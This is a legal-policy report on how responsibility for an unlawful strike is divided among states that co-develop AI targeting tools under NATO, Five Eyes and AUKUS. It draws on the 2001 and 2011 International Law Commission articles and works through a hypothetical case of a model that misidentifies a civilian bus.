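# Allied co-development of military AI and the distribution of legal responsibility

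## The question and the law it rests on

Allied co-development of military AI means that two or more states contribute code, data, testing or money to the same AI system. The term excludes joint purchase, licensed use and hosting, in which a state pays for, uses or houses a finished system without helping to make it. Many co-developed systems help armed forces find and choose targets. When one of these systems contributes to an unlawful strike, usually only one state fired, though several helped make the system. Each state answers separately for its own breaches, under the treaties it has joined, and no treaty divides responsibility for a shared targeting system among the states that made it. In *What responsibility do states bear when using weapons based on artificial intelligence?*, Zigane (2026) asks which state has to answer, for what and to whom, if an AI application picks a target and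 civilians die.

General rules provide much of the answer. Some define when a state has broken international law. Others, the law of war (also called international humanitarian law), limit whom and what a state may attack.

### From sensor to strike

An AI decision-support system is software that sorts data and suggests targets or actions to a person who decides. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has activated it. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, condenses several published military doctrines into a cycle of four phases. Commanders set goals; staff identify targets, list them and choose the means of attack; forces carry out the mission; and analysts assess the result. Decision-support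 software can be used in any phase, though in mid-2025 Blanchard and Bruun thought its use in setting goals was more an aspiration than a reality.

The American Maven Smart System shows the steps in detail. The data company Palantir integrates it for the Pentagon, and NATO allies also use it. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models search live satellite and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Such models typically score each object and report those above a confidence threshold, which somebody has to set. Analysts then review the labels. Another algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike a chosen target, and the user can compare them by distance, fuel and time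 to strike. The user orders the strike on the same screen and watches the effect through the same feeds.

In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets. In an earlier exercise series, an American corps with about 20 people in its targeting cell matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS concludes that the system can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But neither figure shows how long anyone looked at each target, which is what worries lawyers. Blanchard and Bruun point out that a false detection harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. However, people tend to trust automated output over their own judgement, which is known as automation bias.

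Partners can contribute at every step. One state may label the training images, another may build the model, and a third may fly the drone whose video the model analyzes. A partner may also set the threshold, host the software or supply the aircraft. None of them needs to have anyone present when the commander approves the strike.

### NATO, Five Eyes and AUKUS

NATO is an organisation of 32 states founded by the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949, whose members promise to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. Its governing body, the North Atlantic Council, decides by consensus. NATO has permanent staff, multinational headquarters and a command structure, and it can buy and run systems in its own name. It is also a legal person separate from its members, so NATO itself may be legally responsible for a strike under its command.

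Five Eyes is an intelligence arrangement among Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. It grew out of a 1946 British-American agreement on signals intelligence, the interception of communications. It has no council that binds its members and no forces of its own. National agencies deal directly with each other, partly under secret arrangements, and the rules that matter most to them govern who may see information and what they may do with it.

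Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced the AUKUS partnership in September 2021. Its first "pillar", providing Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, rests partly on a treaty among the three countries. The second pillar covers advanced technology, including AI and autonomy, and works mainly through joint projects and changes to each country's export controls.

These arrangements give the partners different kinds of control. NATO can adopt a policy or a set of rules of engagement for a whole operation, provided no member objects. In Five Eyes, the agency that supplied a report can limit its further use, and in AUKUS the governments control who receives the technology. Britain and the United States belong to all three, so a single targeting tool could contain an image governed by one arrangement and code governed by another, and be used in an operation under NATO command.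 None of the three arrangements determines who is legally responsible for a strike that uses the tool.

### States A, B and C

The following chapters use an invented example. State A writes and trains a model that recognises military vehicles in aerial video. State B supplies labelled training images and, during the operation, a live sensor feed. State C's commander looks at the vehicles the model flags and approves strikes. In tests, 95 of every 100 flagged vehicles were military. The commander approves a strike on a flagged vehicle that turns out to be a civilian bus.

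A commander cannot tell from the figure of 95 alone how many of the flagged vehicles will be civilian. Suppose the test set held 100 military and 100 civilian vehicles, and the model flagged 95 of the military ones and 5 of the civilian ones. If the same model is used over a road carrying 100 military and 1,900 civilian vehicles, and its error rates hold, it will flag 95 military vehicles and 95 civilian ones (5% of 1,900), so half the boxes on the commander's screen will be wrong. State A knows how it ran the tests and State B may know the road, but State C has to decide.

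### What makes an act wrongful

The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of jurists, set out the basic rules on when a state is responsible for a breach. They are not a treaty, but lawyers widely regard them as customary law, which binds states without their signature. Article 2 requires that the conduct, whether an action or an omission, be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations.

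Attribution means that the law counts an act as the state's own. Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, including its armed forces. Under Article 7, this holds even when a soldier exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions. Article 13 provides that an act breaches an obligation only if the obligation bound the state at the time. Because allies have not all joined the same treaties, the same act in a joint operation can be a breach for one partner but not for another. A state cannot avoid a finding of breach by showing that its own law allowed the act.

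Boutin, in *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, stresses that state responsibility is objective. Unless the particular obligation includes intent, nobody has to prove intent or fault, and actual damage is not required either. State responsibility does require human conduct, because the law does not treat software as an actor. Some writers see a gap here, since an officer who approves suggestions faster than anyone could assess them contributes very little. Boutin replies that the relevant conduct is then the earlier decision to adopt and deploy the system. Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, likewise finds no special gap for states, because a commander always decides to use the weapon.

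In the example, the approval of the strike is an act of State C. If State A's defence ministry trained the model, the training is an act of State A, and supplying the images is an act of State B. Attributing these acts is easy, but training a model or sending images usually breaches nothing, and the strike, which may well be a breach, is on its face the act of C alone. Article 16, on knowingly aiding another state's wrongful act, is one way to connect A and B to the strike. A state may also breach its own duties while it develops or buys a system.

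### The three targeting duties

The law of war determines whether the strike was a breach. Military lawyers usually group its core targeting rules into distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, as Nasu (2025) does. The main treaty is Additional Protocol I of 1977 to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it but accepts much of its content as customary law.

The principle of distinction requires an attacker to direct attacks only at combatants, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. It therefore prohibits directing an attack at a bus carrying civilians to work.

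Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target when the expected harm to nearby civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. It would have been the commander's main legal question if the model had correctly flagged an army truck and the bus had been driving beside it. Because the bus was itself the target, the main rules at issue are distinction and precautions.

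Article 57 of the Protocol, on precautions, requires constant care to spare civilians, and those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The duty applies throughout planning and execution, so it covers the weeks in which staff build the target list. A state can breach it without breaching the rule of distinction, which matters when a tool has produced that list.

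On 28 February 2026, US missiles destroyed a school in Minab, Iran. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) puts the death toll at more than 165; a United Nations mission later reported 157 deaths. A preliminary military investigation attributed the strike to a targeting error. The site had once been military, but it had housed a school for at least a decade, as commercial satellite images showed. *When Intelligence Fails* therefore argues that the attack is hard to reconcile with a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It says the failure probably occurred in target development, where US doctrine requires officers to check old database entries against current intelligence.

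How far AI contributed remains unsettled. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry as of 23 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) notes that AI could have amplified the bad intelligence without creating it. This is the more worrying possibility for allies, because an outdated label in one state's database can become a high-confidence detection on another state's screen, and the officer who sees it may not know how old the label is.

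### When a mistake is no breach

American officials called Minab a mistake, and Lawfare asks what legal difference that makes. The law of state responsibility itself offers little help to a mistaken state. The 2001 Articles list six circumstances that excuse an otherwise wrongful act: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure, distress and necessity. Mistake is not on the list, and *Mistake of fact (Law of State responsibility)*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, finds only a few opinions in favour of adding it. Force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes compliance materially impossible, might cover a simple mechanical malfunction. It is a poor fit for the bus case, because State A's testers had measured the false detections in advance and Article 23 denies the excuse to a state that assumed the risk.

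A mistake can therefore help State C only if the duty of distinction itself allows for mistakes. Lawyers disagree about whether it does, and Pacholska sets out both readings. On the objective reading, the Protocol's basic rules on distinction do not mention intent, whereas its provisions on grave breaches, the most serious violations, expressly require wilfulness. The drafters could have included a mental element in the basic rules but did not. The opposing reading relies on the word "directed". On this view, commanders direct an attack at civilians only if they mean to hit civilians, so a commander who honestly and reasonably mistakes a bus for an army truck has not done so.

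Pacholska finds more support for the opposing reading in practice, though she calls that support modest. In 2005 the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to rule on states' responsibility for violations of the law of war, accepted that Eritrean shelling had destroyed civilian property but found no sign that Eritrea had intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the High Court in London, ruling on arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described distinction as a ban on intentional attacks against civilians, though arguably only in passing. Israel, New Zealand and the United States have taken similar positions. This support is thin, and the Claims Commission also named indiscriminate attacks as unlawful, so it did not make intent the only test. Pacholska concludes only that it is "defensible" to hold that an honest and reasonable mistake is not a breach.

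Much then depends on what counts as "reasonable". Just Security describes the American position as a good-faith qualifier, under which a reasonable belief that the target is lawful satisfies the duty, and adds that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful. The qualifier protects a commander who was wrong despite taking feasible precautions, but not one who skipped them. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024) opens with the American attack of October 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 staff and patients and which the US commander told the Senate was a mistake. Pacholska cites the military's own investigation of the attack as an example of the common view that an unintended attack on civilians breaches the duties of both precaution and distinction when it results from a failure to take feasible precautions. Hathaway and Khan argue more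 broadly that the law holds states, as well as individuals, responsible for preventing certain mistakes.

So calling the bus case a "mistake" does not decide it. If State C's commander had an intelligence report of an enemy convoy on that road, watched the video for as long as the situation allowed, and saw nothing that suggested civilians, then C has probably breached nothing on the reading that Pacholska defends. In that case A and B cannot be responsible under Article 16 either, because it requires a wrongful act by the state they helped. If the commander instead approved the box after two seconds, when a longer look at the same video would have shown passengers boarding at a stop, then C has failed to do everything feasible, and the model's 95% does not excuse that.

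In a harder case between these two, State A's engineers know that the model confuses buses with covered trucks but have not told State C, whose commander does everything that seems sensible with the information on the screen. State C may then have made a reasonable mistake in firing, and State A, which knew about the flaw, did not fire. Boutin would still hold State C to a duty to seek out information about a system it acquires, and would not accept wilful blindness as an excuse. But that duty helps only to the extent that State C could have discovered the flaw by asking or testing.

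## What NATO, Five Eyes and AUKUS build and run together

How State C got the model strongly affects whether it could have found out that the model confuses buses with covered trucks. Allies share AI tools in four ways, which differ in what a partner can see of a tool's workings and what it can change.

In co-development, each partner has engineers who have seen at least some of the training data and test results. Partners in a joint purchase mostly know only what they learn from the contract and the acceptance tests. Under licensed use, a state runs a tool that another state or a company controls, within the owner's limits. A host provides a building, power and a network connection for a partner's system, and may know little about what the system does. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency was in roughly this position when it hosted a partner's system from 2013 to 2020. A state that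 contributes money is a co-developer if the software is still being built and a buyer if it is finished.

Most real projects mix these arrangements, but one recent agreement is a fairly pure case of using a partner's tool. In March 2026, Australia agreed to give New Zealand access to the Persistent Cyber Training Environment, a platform for cyber exercises that the US military developed (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). The memorandum reserves part of Australia's share of the platform for New Zealand and sets the security and administrative terms, according to Defence Connect's *Australian, New Zealand military leadership sign cyber domain collaboration agreement* (2026). New Zealand therefore gets an American tool on terms it agreed with Australia. A bug in a training platform is unlikely to kill anyone, but a small ally could get a targeting tool the same way. New Zealand, for example,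 might then have to go through Australia to ask the US about the tool's flaws.

### NATO's version of Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025. Its Communications and Information Agency, which buys and runs the alliance's networks, made the purchase for Allied Command Operations, which plans and conducts NATO's operations. The price is not public. NATO (2026) reported that on 26 June 2026 the agency told the command's headquarters by letter that the system had reached "full technical operational capability" on 22 June and met all the command's requirements. NATO's Security Accreditation Board separately cleared it for the alliance's classified network. Colonel Arnel David, the American who directs NATO's Task Force Maven, said the clearance covers "everything, including exercises, missions and activities".

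Neither milestone measures accuracy. Security accreditation concerns the protection of secrets, and NATO's announcement does not list the requirements the system met. It does mention extensive testing, including at the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, but the German general in charge of the exercise centre described a test of automated scripting and of the opposing force's responses, meaning a test of how the software helped stage the exercise. The announcement gives no error rate for target detection.

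NATO describes the system as a platform that connects command-and-control systems across the alliance. In SIGNAL Media's *NATO’s ‘Digital Lethality Branch’ Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability*, Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, the task force's chief of AI, says the platform moves data from NATO's joint targeting system to its intelligence software and on to the watch desk of the joint operations centre, and combines the data. A wrong entry in one can therefore appear in the others, where the officer reading it may not know its source.

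The platform can run any AI model. NATO names the French company Mistral AI and the American company Meta as suppliers and plans to add more. Both are best known for language models, which can summarise reports but differ from the computer-vision models that draw boxes around vehicles. NATO has not identified the particular models, and its announcement does not specify whether any of them detects objects in images or, if one does, who would set the confidence threshold.

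The system has more than 10,000 users, but SIGNAL Media counts only eight people in the task force, under two US Army officers. David expects the team to double within months. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, cites a post by David according to which more than 50 applications were added to the system and released to its users during 2025. David does not say there who wrote them. If NATO's own officers wrote them, the alliance is developing the system as well as buying it, and an officer who writes an application that ranks targets is one of its developers, whatever the arrangement is called in the contract.

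David, the programme's director, says that NATO has full sovereignty over the system. It owns the data, runs the software on servers in its own data centre, and controls every revision and update. Fiona Bradley of Palantir, the supplier, goes further and says that the alliance owns all the software. The contract is not public, so it is unclear whether NATO owns Palantir's source code or only a copy that it can run and configure. With only a copy, NATO could raise a threshold that produced too many false detections, but it might need Palantir's help to find out why the software made them. The Pentagon has taken a different approach with commercial software. In Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, says he would rather pay for a licence than own the product.

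NATO's control of the data is easier to see. A member that supplies intelligence can restrict its use, and the task force builds that restriction into the software. Lubecke gives the example of an image that a member state has marked "not for targeting". A tag in the image's metadata prevents officers from using it in the targeting workflow by mistake. Encryption binds the tag to the image wherever it goes, which is the purpose of NATO standards 4774 and 4778, and David says the system meets both. This is better than relying on people to notice the restrictions, but the software can enforce only those that someone has written. It would let through an unrestricted satellite image that was ten years out of date, and old information of this sort probably led to the Minab strike.

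Lubecke also expects people to do less as warfare becomes more autonomous. He argues that machines must communicate directly with each other and that "the human can only get involved when they have to", while keeping enough agency to change the course of a fight that is going badly. This is his view of where war is heading, and NATO has not adopted it as a rule for approving strikes, but he helps lead the small team that configures the system.

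### AUKUS: models that three states wrote

The AI work under AUKUS is co-development in the strict sense, because all three governments contribute software and data. Its first public trial took place at a British airbase in April 2023. Brookes's *AUKUS Pillar II* reports that a working group of 70 people put jointly developed models on the partners' drones, exchanged them between aircraft, and retrained them in flight.

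Retraining a model in flight is useful when the enemy changes its camouflage, but it undermines the usual practice of testing a version and then fielding it. If the drone over State C's road retrains State A's model on State B's sensor feed, then an hour later the figure of 95 military vehicles in every 100 flagged describes a model the drone no longer uses. Nobody has tested the new model, which all three states helped produce.

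The three states next linked their algorithms in sequence to support target detection and decision-making at Project Convergence Capstone Four, a US-led experiment in 2024 (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). Their aircraft flew together while a team on the ground worked on models that detected targets for simulated strikes. The department does not say in its account which state's algorithm did which job.

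A chain of programs can be wrong more often than any one program in it. Suppose one state's program finds vehicles, a second state's decides which are military, and a third state's picks out the most urgent. If each is right 95% of the time when it receives a correct input, the whole chain is right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). Each state could truthfully report a 95% success rate for its own program. Only a test of the complete chain would produce the lower figure, and one of the partners has to take on that test.

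The partners also pool training data. Kimberly Sablon, then the US Defense Department's principal director for trusted AI and autonomy, said the coalition was stronger because it no longer trained its systems solely on American operational data. That is plausible, because a model trained only on American footage may do badly over other terrain. But pooling also means that more states can introduce bad labels. Australia's defence science agency has sought contractors to prepare AUKUS data and asked them to explore automated labelling, including "weak supervision", in which simple rules or other models produce rough labels in place of people. According to iTnews' *Defence making data prep moves under 'opaque' AUKUS pillar*, Australia's Defence Department answered the outlet's detailed questions about the work with one line from its own requirements document. That reply does not show how many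 labels people have checked.

By July 2025 the partners were using the tools in Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia. The Australian Department of Defence says they used AI on uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and vessels to detect and delay a mock amphibious landing, and that their personnel carried out simulated strikes under the direction of a military headquarters. In March 2026, on Salisbury Plain in England, the partners tested a shared command hub that passed mission data and sensor information between national platforms in near real time.

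The submarine-detection software has come closest to ordinary military use. Also at Talisman Sabre in 2025, the partners ran jointly developed algorithms for the first time on an Australian P-8A, a maritime patrol aircraft that drops sonobuoys, floating devices that listen for submarines. The algorithms analyse data from all three countries' sonobuoys and, according to the department, help crews to locate and identify submarines faster than human operators could alone. iTnews' *AUKUS partners to expand AI in submarine tracking* describes an earlier joint statement in which defence ministers mentioned AI work on the three countries' sonobuoy data. Britain helped to develop the algorithms and flies the same type of aircraft, but according to an undated Royal Australian Air Force page, the algorithms are not yet on British P-8s and their integration is a future step.

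Civilians seldom travel in submarines, so a false detection is less likely to kill civilians than it would be when the targets are vehicles on a road. The more likely mistake is attacking a submarine that belongs to an ally or to a state outside the war. That would raise legal questions other than distinction, and possibly larger ones.

On 30 May 2026 the three defence ministers announced what they call the first signature project of AUKUS's second pillar, which will develop payloads and supporting systems for uncrewed undersea vehicles, with delivery from 2027. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists the missions as strike, surveillance, mine countermeasures and the protection of seabed infrastructure, and says that the payloads will work on any partner's vehicles. A British vehicle could therefore carry a payload that Australians and Americans helped to design. The announcement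 does not mention AI, so it is unclear whether software will choose targets for the strike payloads. It also does not say how the partners will split the cost. The only sum that Brookes reports for the second pillar is A$151.6 million, which Australia set aside in its 2023 budget for all of the pillar's technologies.

### Project Arcadia

The Five Eyes countries' shared project is a network. In July 2025 the DoD Inspector General (2025), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the United States still exchanged classified information with its allies over separate connections. The US strategy calls for a single network on which every approved partner can see and act on every other partner's command system. Through Project Arcadia, the five countries are trying to close much of that gap among themselves.

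Accounts of Arcadia differ in how ambitious they make it sound. The US Department of War's *Forging the Digital Battlespace* (2026), a press release from the former Department of Defense, describes Arcadia as the infrastructure for putting AI to military use and managing command-and-control data. The aim is a "common operating picture", a single up-to-date view of the battlefield that all the partners share. Otago Daily Times' *NZ joins US project to accelerate AI warfighting* (2026), a report by the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, describes the purpose more bluntly, as bringing the five countries up to the attack speeds of the Iran war. The office of New Zealand's defence minister described an upgrade to the systems the country already uses to communicate with its partners. In internal briefings that the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) released in August, officers call Arcadia a "next-generation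 digital information sharing environment".

Paul Buchanan, a security analyst who once consulted for US intelligence, dismissed the American account as hyperbole. In the Otago Daily Times article *DoW AI war project info ‘delusional’*, he called the project the latest reinvention of interoperability with AI added, and the partners' summit in May 2026 "nothing of significance". His criticism of the press release is fair, but in briefings written for their superiors, New Zealand officers predict that Arcadia will become "foundational" to how the country plans and carries out operations with its partners. The governments' published material does not show that Arcadia itself will select targets. It looks more like the layer that would run targeting tools and carry their data, so it would most likely contribute to a wrongful strike by losing a label or making an outdated report appear current.

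The five countries' digital chiefs met at the Pentagon for four days in early May 2026. Their twice-yearly meeting comprises a forum of chief information officers, a forum of chief data officers, and a board for communications and electronics, according to the US Department of War's press release, *Partner Nations Hammer Out Foundation for Digital Transformation at Leadership Summit*. According to the same release, the meeting produced a binding commitment to use Arcadia. New Zealand briefings written a month earlier describe the underlying memorandum of understanding, under which the five will jointly fund, develop and sustain the system. A Cooperative Program Office will coordinate the work and deliver some parts centrally. Joint funding and development make Arcadia co-development, even for a country that contributes little code.

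New Zealand's contribution is small. By April 2026 the Defence Force had spent NZ$3.3 million in capital on its national part, and a September 2025 report mentions one full-time staff member as a non-financial contribution. According to the briefings, the partners will share costs "equitably", but New Zealand's share and the overall ceiling are redacted. New Zealand's officers argued that the country would gain capabilities far beyond what it could afford alone. They also warned that without the memorandum it would be "effectively cut off" from future information exchanges among the five and might become a less trusted and less influential partner.

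This bargaining position matters for responsibility, because a state that expects to lose its allies' information if it stays out will find it hard to insist on seeing test results or to refuse a component it distrusts. New Zealand does have some influence, since according to the briefings it chaired the digital leaders' summit in 2024 and 2025 and shaped much of the concept.

According to News Wire's *NZ warned it would be cut off from Five Eyes without Arcadia* (2026), an AI-written summary of RNZ's reporting, Arcadia will take six years to build, with a request for more money in New Zealand's 2027 budget. The partners appear to have signed the memorandum in May 2026, though the Defence Force had not confirmed the date. The Defence Force's own digital modernisation programme, which must be ready to connect to Arcadia, runs in two stages from 2027 to 2033 and includes an "initial sovereign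 AI" in the first.

Officers describe the design as a federation with "common standards without loss of national control". Each country keeps its own platforms and connects them through a shared layer. New Zealand's current practice is stricter. In February 2026 the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) said in response to an information request that it releases no intelligence through partners' command-and-control systems and has no specific arrangements for doing so. In April the New Zealand Defence Force (2026) claimed complete control over what its battle management system shares with American ones. Activity-specific agreements and secret national caveats govern information that its personnel create on a partner's system. If Arcadia puts intelligence and command data into one common picture, as Washington intends, the force will need to revise its February answer.

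Australia has disclosed much less, although the Americans gave it the job of hosting the next round of meetings. In October 2026, iTnews' *Defence quiet on Australia's role in Five Eyes AI program Arcadia* reported on the Defence Department's silence. The next summit was due in Sydney in November 2026, and as of early December no results appear to be public.

### Who supplies what

The table shows what the governments and their suppliers have disclosed. "Not public" means their announcements omit the point or a government has withheld it.

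| System | Arrangement | Code | Data | Hosting | Money | Decision to strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO Maven Smart System | Purchase, with applications added later | Palantir; models from Mistral AI and Meta; authors of the added applications not public | NATO and its members, with members' restrictions | NATO servers and data centres | NATO; price not public | Not public |
| AUKUS target-detection trials, 2023–2025 | Co-development | All three states; division not public | All three states; shares not public | Partners' drones and other uncrewed vehicles; ground systems not public | Not public for each trial | Simulated strikes only; under a military headquarters in 2025 |
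| AUKUS submarine detection | Co-development | All three states; division not public | Sonobuoys of all three states | Australian P-8A; not yet British P-8s | Not public | Not public |
| AUKUS undersea payloads, from 2027 | Co-development | Not public | Not public | Any partner's undersea vehicles | Not public | Not public |
| Project Arcadia | Co-development | Joint programme office and national teams; division not public | All five states | National platforms and a shared layer; location of central parts not public | All five states; shares not public | Not public; New Zealand expects no loss of national control |
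| Cyber training platform | Use of a partner's tool | United States | Training content from Australia and New Zealand | Not public | Not public | None: training only |

Governments have good reasons to keep some of this secret. An enemy who knew the confidence threshold could disguise its trucks just well enough to stay below it. But an enemy would seem to gain little from learning whether Britain or Australia trained a particular detector, or which partner tested the finished chain, and an investigator would need those facts to find out which state knew of a flaw before a strike.

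The lack of answers about who decides matters even more when partners operate each other's machines. In October 2024, operators in the United States remotely controlled uncrewed systems near Jervis Bay in Australia, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled systems off the American coast. If one of those systems had been armed and had sunk a fishing boat, one state might have owned the system, an officer from a second might have been controlling it, and a third might have written the software that classified the boat as hostile.

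## Whose act is it? Attributing a strike to one state, several states or NATO

If the armed vessel off Jervis Bay had sunk a fishing boat, investigators would first have to work out what each person did and for whom that person was acting. The law attributes the act of the officer at the controls separately from that of the engineers who wrote the classifier. Only then would investigators ask whether either act breached an obligation. In a 2004 draft commentary, the United Nations International Law Commission noted that practice often skips the attribution of acts and goes straight to who is responsible.

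### A state's own people

Article 4 of the 2001 Articles attributes to a state the conduct of its organs, whatever their function or rank, which settles most of the bus case. The International Law Commission notes in its commentary that claims tribunals applied the rule to mayors and police officers, so it also covers a corporal who labels images. The rule covers commercial dealings too, so State C acts when its procurement office signs for the model, although breaking that contract would not in itself break international law.

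The strike is therefore still C's act, even though A's model drew the box. The Commission treats its attribution rules as exhaustive unless states have agreed otherwise, so no other rule assigns an attack to whoever contributed most to it. Ordinarily, A and B are responsible only for their own conduct, which may include knowingly helping C (Article 16).

The rule is simple, but applying it requires evidence. The Commission quotes the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which required claimants to identify "with reasonable certainty the actors and their association with the State". An investigator relying on the published accounts of the AUKUS trials would not have the actors' names.

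### Engineers on loan

Allies often lend each other staff, and Article 6 determines when a lent organ acts for the borrowing state. The organ must act with that state's consent, for its purposes, as part of its machinery and under its "exclusive direction and control". It must also exercise that state's governmental authority. The Commission expressly excludes ordinary cooperation between states, including troops who are sent to help an ally but stay under their own government's authority.

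In its main illustration, a British consul in Persia, temporarily in charge of the French consulate, lost some papers, and an arbitrator held that Britain was not responsible for his negligence in that role. By contrast, Swiss police working in Liechtenstein were governed only by Swiss law, and the European Commission of Human Rights treated them as exercising Swiss authority even though Liechtenstein had agreed to their presence.

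In a variation of the example, State A's engineers sit in C's headquarters during the operation and retune the model as the light fades. If they still report to A's ministry, and A decides which changes they may make, the tuning is A's act. If A has handed them over completely, and C's officers give every order, it is C's act. The second arrangement is probably rare for AI, since a state that lends engineers usually wants to protect its code. But if that state insists on approving each change, the tuning remains its own act.

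Neither version makes the strike A's act. Retuning a detector changes what the commander sees, but the commander still decides. This is less clear if the engineers adjust the model to pick out one particular vehicle, because they are then helping to choose the target.

### Contractors, and partners who give orders

Many of these engineers would work for companies, and Article 6 does not cover private people who were never organs of the lending state. Article 8 may cover them, because it attributes private conduct to a state if the person acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of the three is enough, but it must relate to the wrongful conduct.

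Courts have disagreed about how much control a state must have over a group for the group's acts to count as its own. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States had financed and supported the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but that the rebels' violations would count as American acts only if the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they occurred. In 1999 the appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred "overall control", which includes helping to plan and supervise a group's operations. The International Law Commission points out that the tribunal was deciding a different question, namely which rules of the law of war applied.

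On the stricter test, if A's ministry tells its contractor to release the model despite the known confusion between buses and covered trucks, the release is A's act. If the contractor hides the problem, the concealment is not A's act merely because A paid for the work, though A's failure to test the model would be. Article 5 separately covers firms that a state's law empowers to exercise public authority. A company licensed to run a prison can qualify, but one that only sells software to the defence ministry ordinarily would not.

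Article 8 concerns people and groups, while Article 17 applies when one state directs another. Under Article 17, a state that "directs and controls" another's wrongful act is responsible for the whole act if it knew the circumstances and would itself have been bound by the same obligation. The commentary reproduced in the United Nations' *Direction and control exercised over the commission of an internationally wrongful act* defines control as domination of the wrongful conduct, and direction as actual direction "of an operative kind". Oversight, influence and suggestion are not enough. The Commission's example is the Italian police who forced their way into a basilica in German-occupied Rome in 1944.

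State A does not direct State C's strike when A's software only suggests a target by drawing a yellow box on the screen. A would come closer to directing C if the software hid the video and A's officers told C's crews when to fire, but A would still not dominate C if C could refuse. C would also remain responsible, because states have no defence of superior orders.

### Two states, one strike

Suppose instead that B's drone crew also holds a laser on the bus while streaming video, and the bomb from C's aircraft follows the beam. B's own forces are taking part in the attack, so B's duties of distinction and precaution apply to what its crew does. If both states breached those duties, the strike may be wrongful for each of them.

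Article 47 covers cases where several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may hold any of them responsible, and no state's responsibility is reduced because others share it. The injured state may not recover more than its loss. The Commission's examples include states that carry out an entire operation together and states that act through a common organ, such as a joint authority that manages a boundary river. A joint cell that chose targets on behalf of A, B and C could be a common organ, and its choices would then be acts of all three. Project Arcadia's Cooperative Program Office might be one for the software it delivers, but that depends on terms the five governments have not published in full.

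Nauru's case against Australia shows that a claimant may be able to sue one of several states involved in the same conduct without suing the others. Australia, Britain and New Zealand had jointly held the island as a trust territory, and Nauru sued Australia alone over phosphate mining. Australia objected that the other two had to be part of the case. The International Court of Justice rejected the objection in 1992 but left open whether Australia would owe compensation for all of the damage or only part of it. Australia settled, and the other two governments later agreed to contribute.

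Article 47 does not cover separate wrongful acts that lead to the same damage. The leading case on such acts is Corfu Channel (1949), in which British warships struck mines in Albanian waters that Yugoslavia appears to have laid. The Court held Albania responsible because Albania knew or should have known of the mines and failed to warn the ships. Nobody suggested that Yugoslavia's role reduced what Albania owed.

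State A's engineers know that the model confuses buses with covered trucks and say nothing. Their silence is plainly A's conduct, and it puts A in a position somewhat like Albania's in the Corfu Channel case. But Albania breached its own duty to warn ships in its waters, whereas A's silence is wrongful only if some rule obliged A to speak.

### When NATO is the actor

In 1951 the members agreed in Ottawa that NATO would have legal personality, with the capacity to make contracts, own property and bring legal proceedings. A 1952 protocol gives the same status to its supreme headquarters. These agreements mainly concern the organisation's position in its members' courts, but lawyers generally accept that NATO is also a person in international law.

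The Commission adopted parallel rules for such bodies on 3 June 2011, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011). They carry less weight than the 2001 Articles because there was less practice to build on. The Commission acknowledged that their authority would depend on how states and organisations received them.

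Under these rules, an organisation is responsible for the conduct of its own organs and agents. If a state lends it an organ that still acts partly for the state, such as a national contingent, Article 7 attributes the organ's conduct to the organisation only where the organisation "exercises effective control over that conduct", in the wording reproduced by the International Law Students Association. The test applies to the particular conduct, so a battalion's actions may be attributed to NATO on one day and to its own government on the next.

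Suppose an officer from State B holds a staff post at a NATO headquarters and sets the confidence threshold for every ally in the operation. On the road with 100 military and 1,900 civilian vehicles, the model might flag 80 military and 19 civilian vehicles at a high threshold, so about a fifth of the flagged vehicles are civilian. The officer lowers the threshold, and the model flags 95 of each, so half are civilian. State C's aircraft, under NATO operational control, then strikes the bus.

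If the officer works only for NATO superiors, setting the threshold is NATO's act and the officer's nationality is irrelevant. If the officer called B's defence ministry and lowered the threshold on its instructions, lowering it is also B's act. Membership alone does not make B responsible for NATO's act. Under the 2011 Articles, a member is responsible for the organisation's wrongful act if it accepted responsibility towards the victim or led the victim to rely on its responsibility. Separate rules cover members that help the organisation commit a wrongful act or use it to evade their own obligations.

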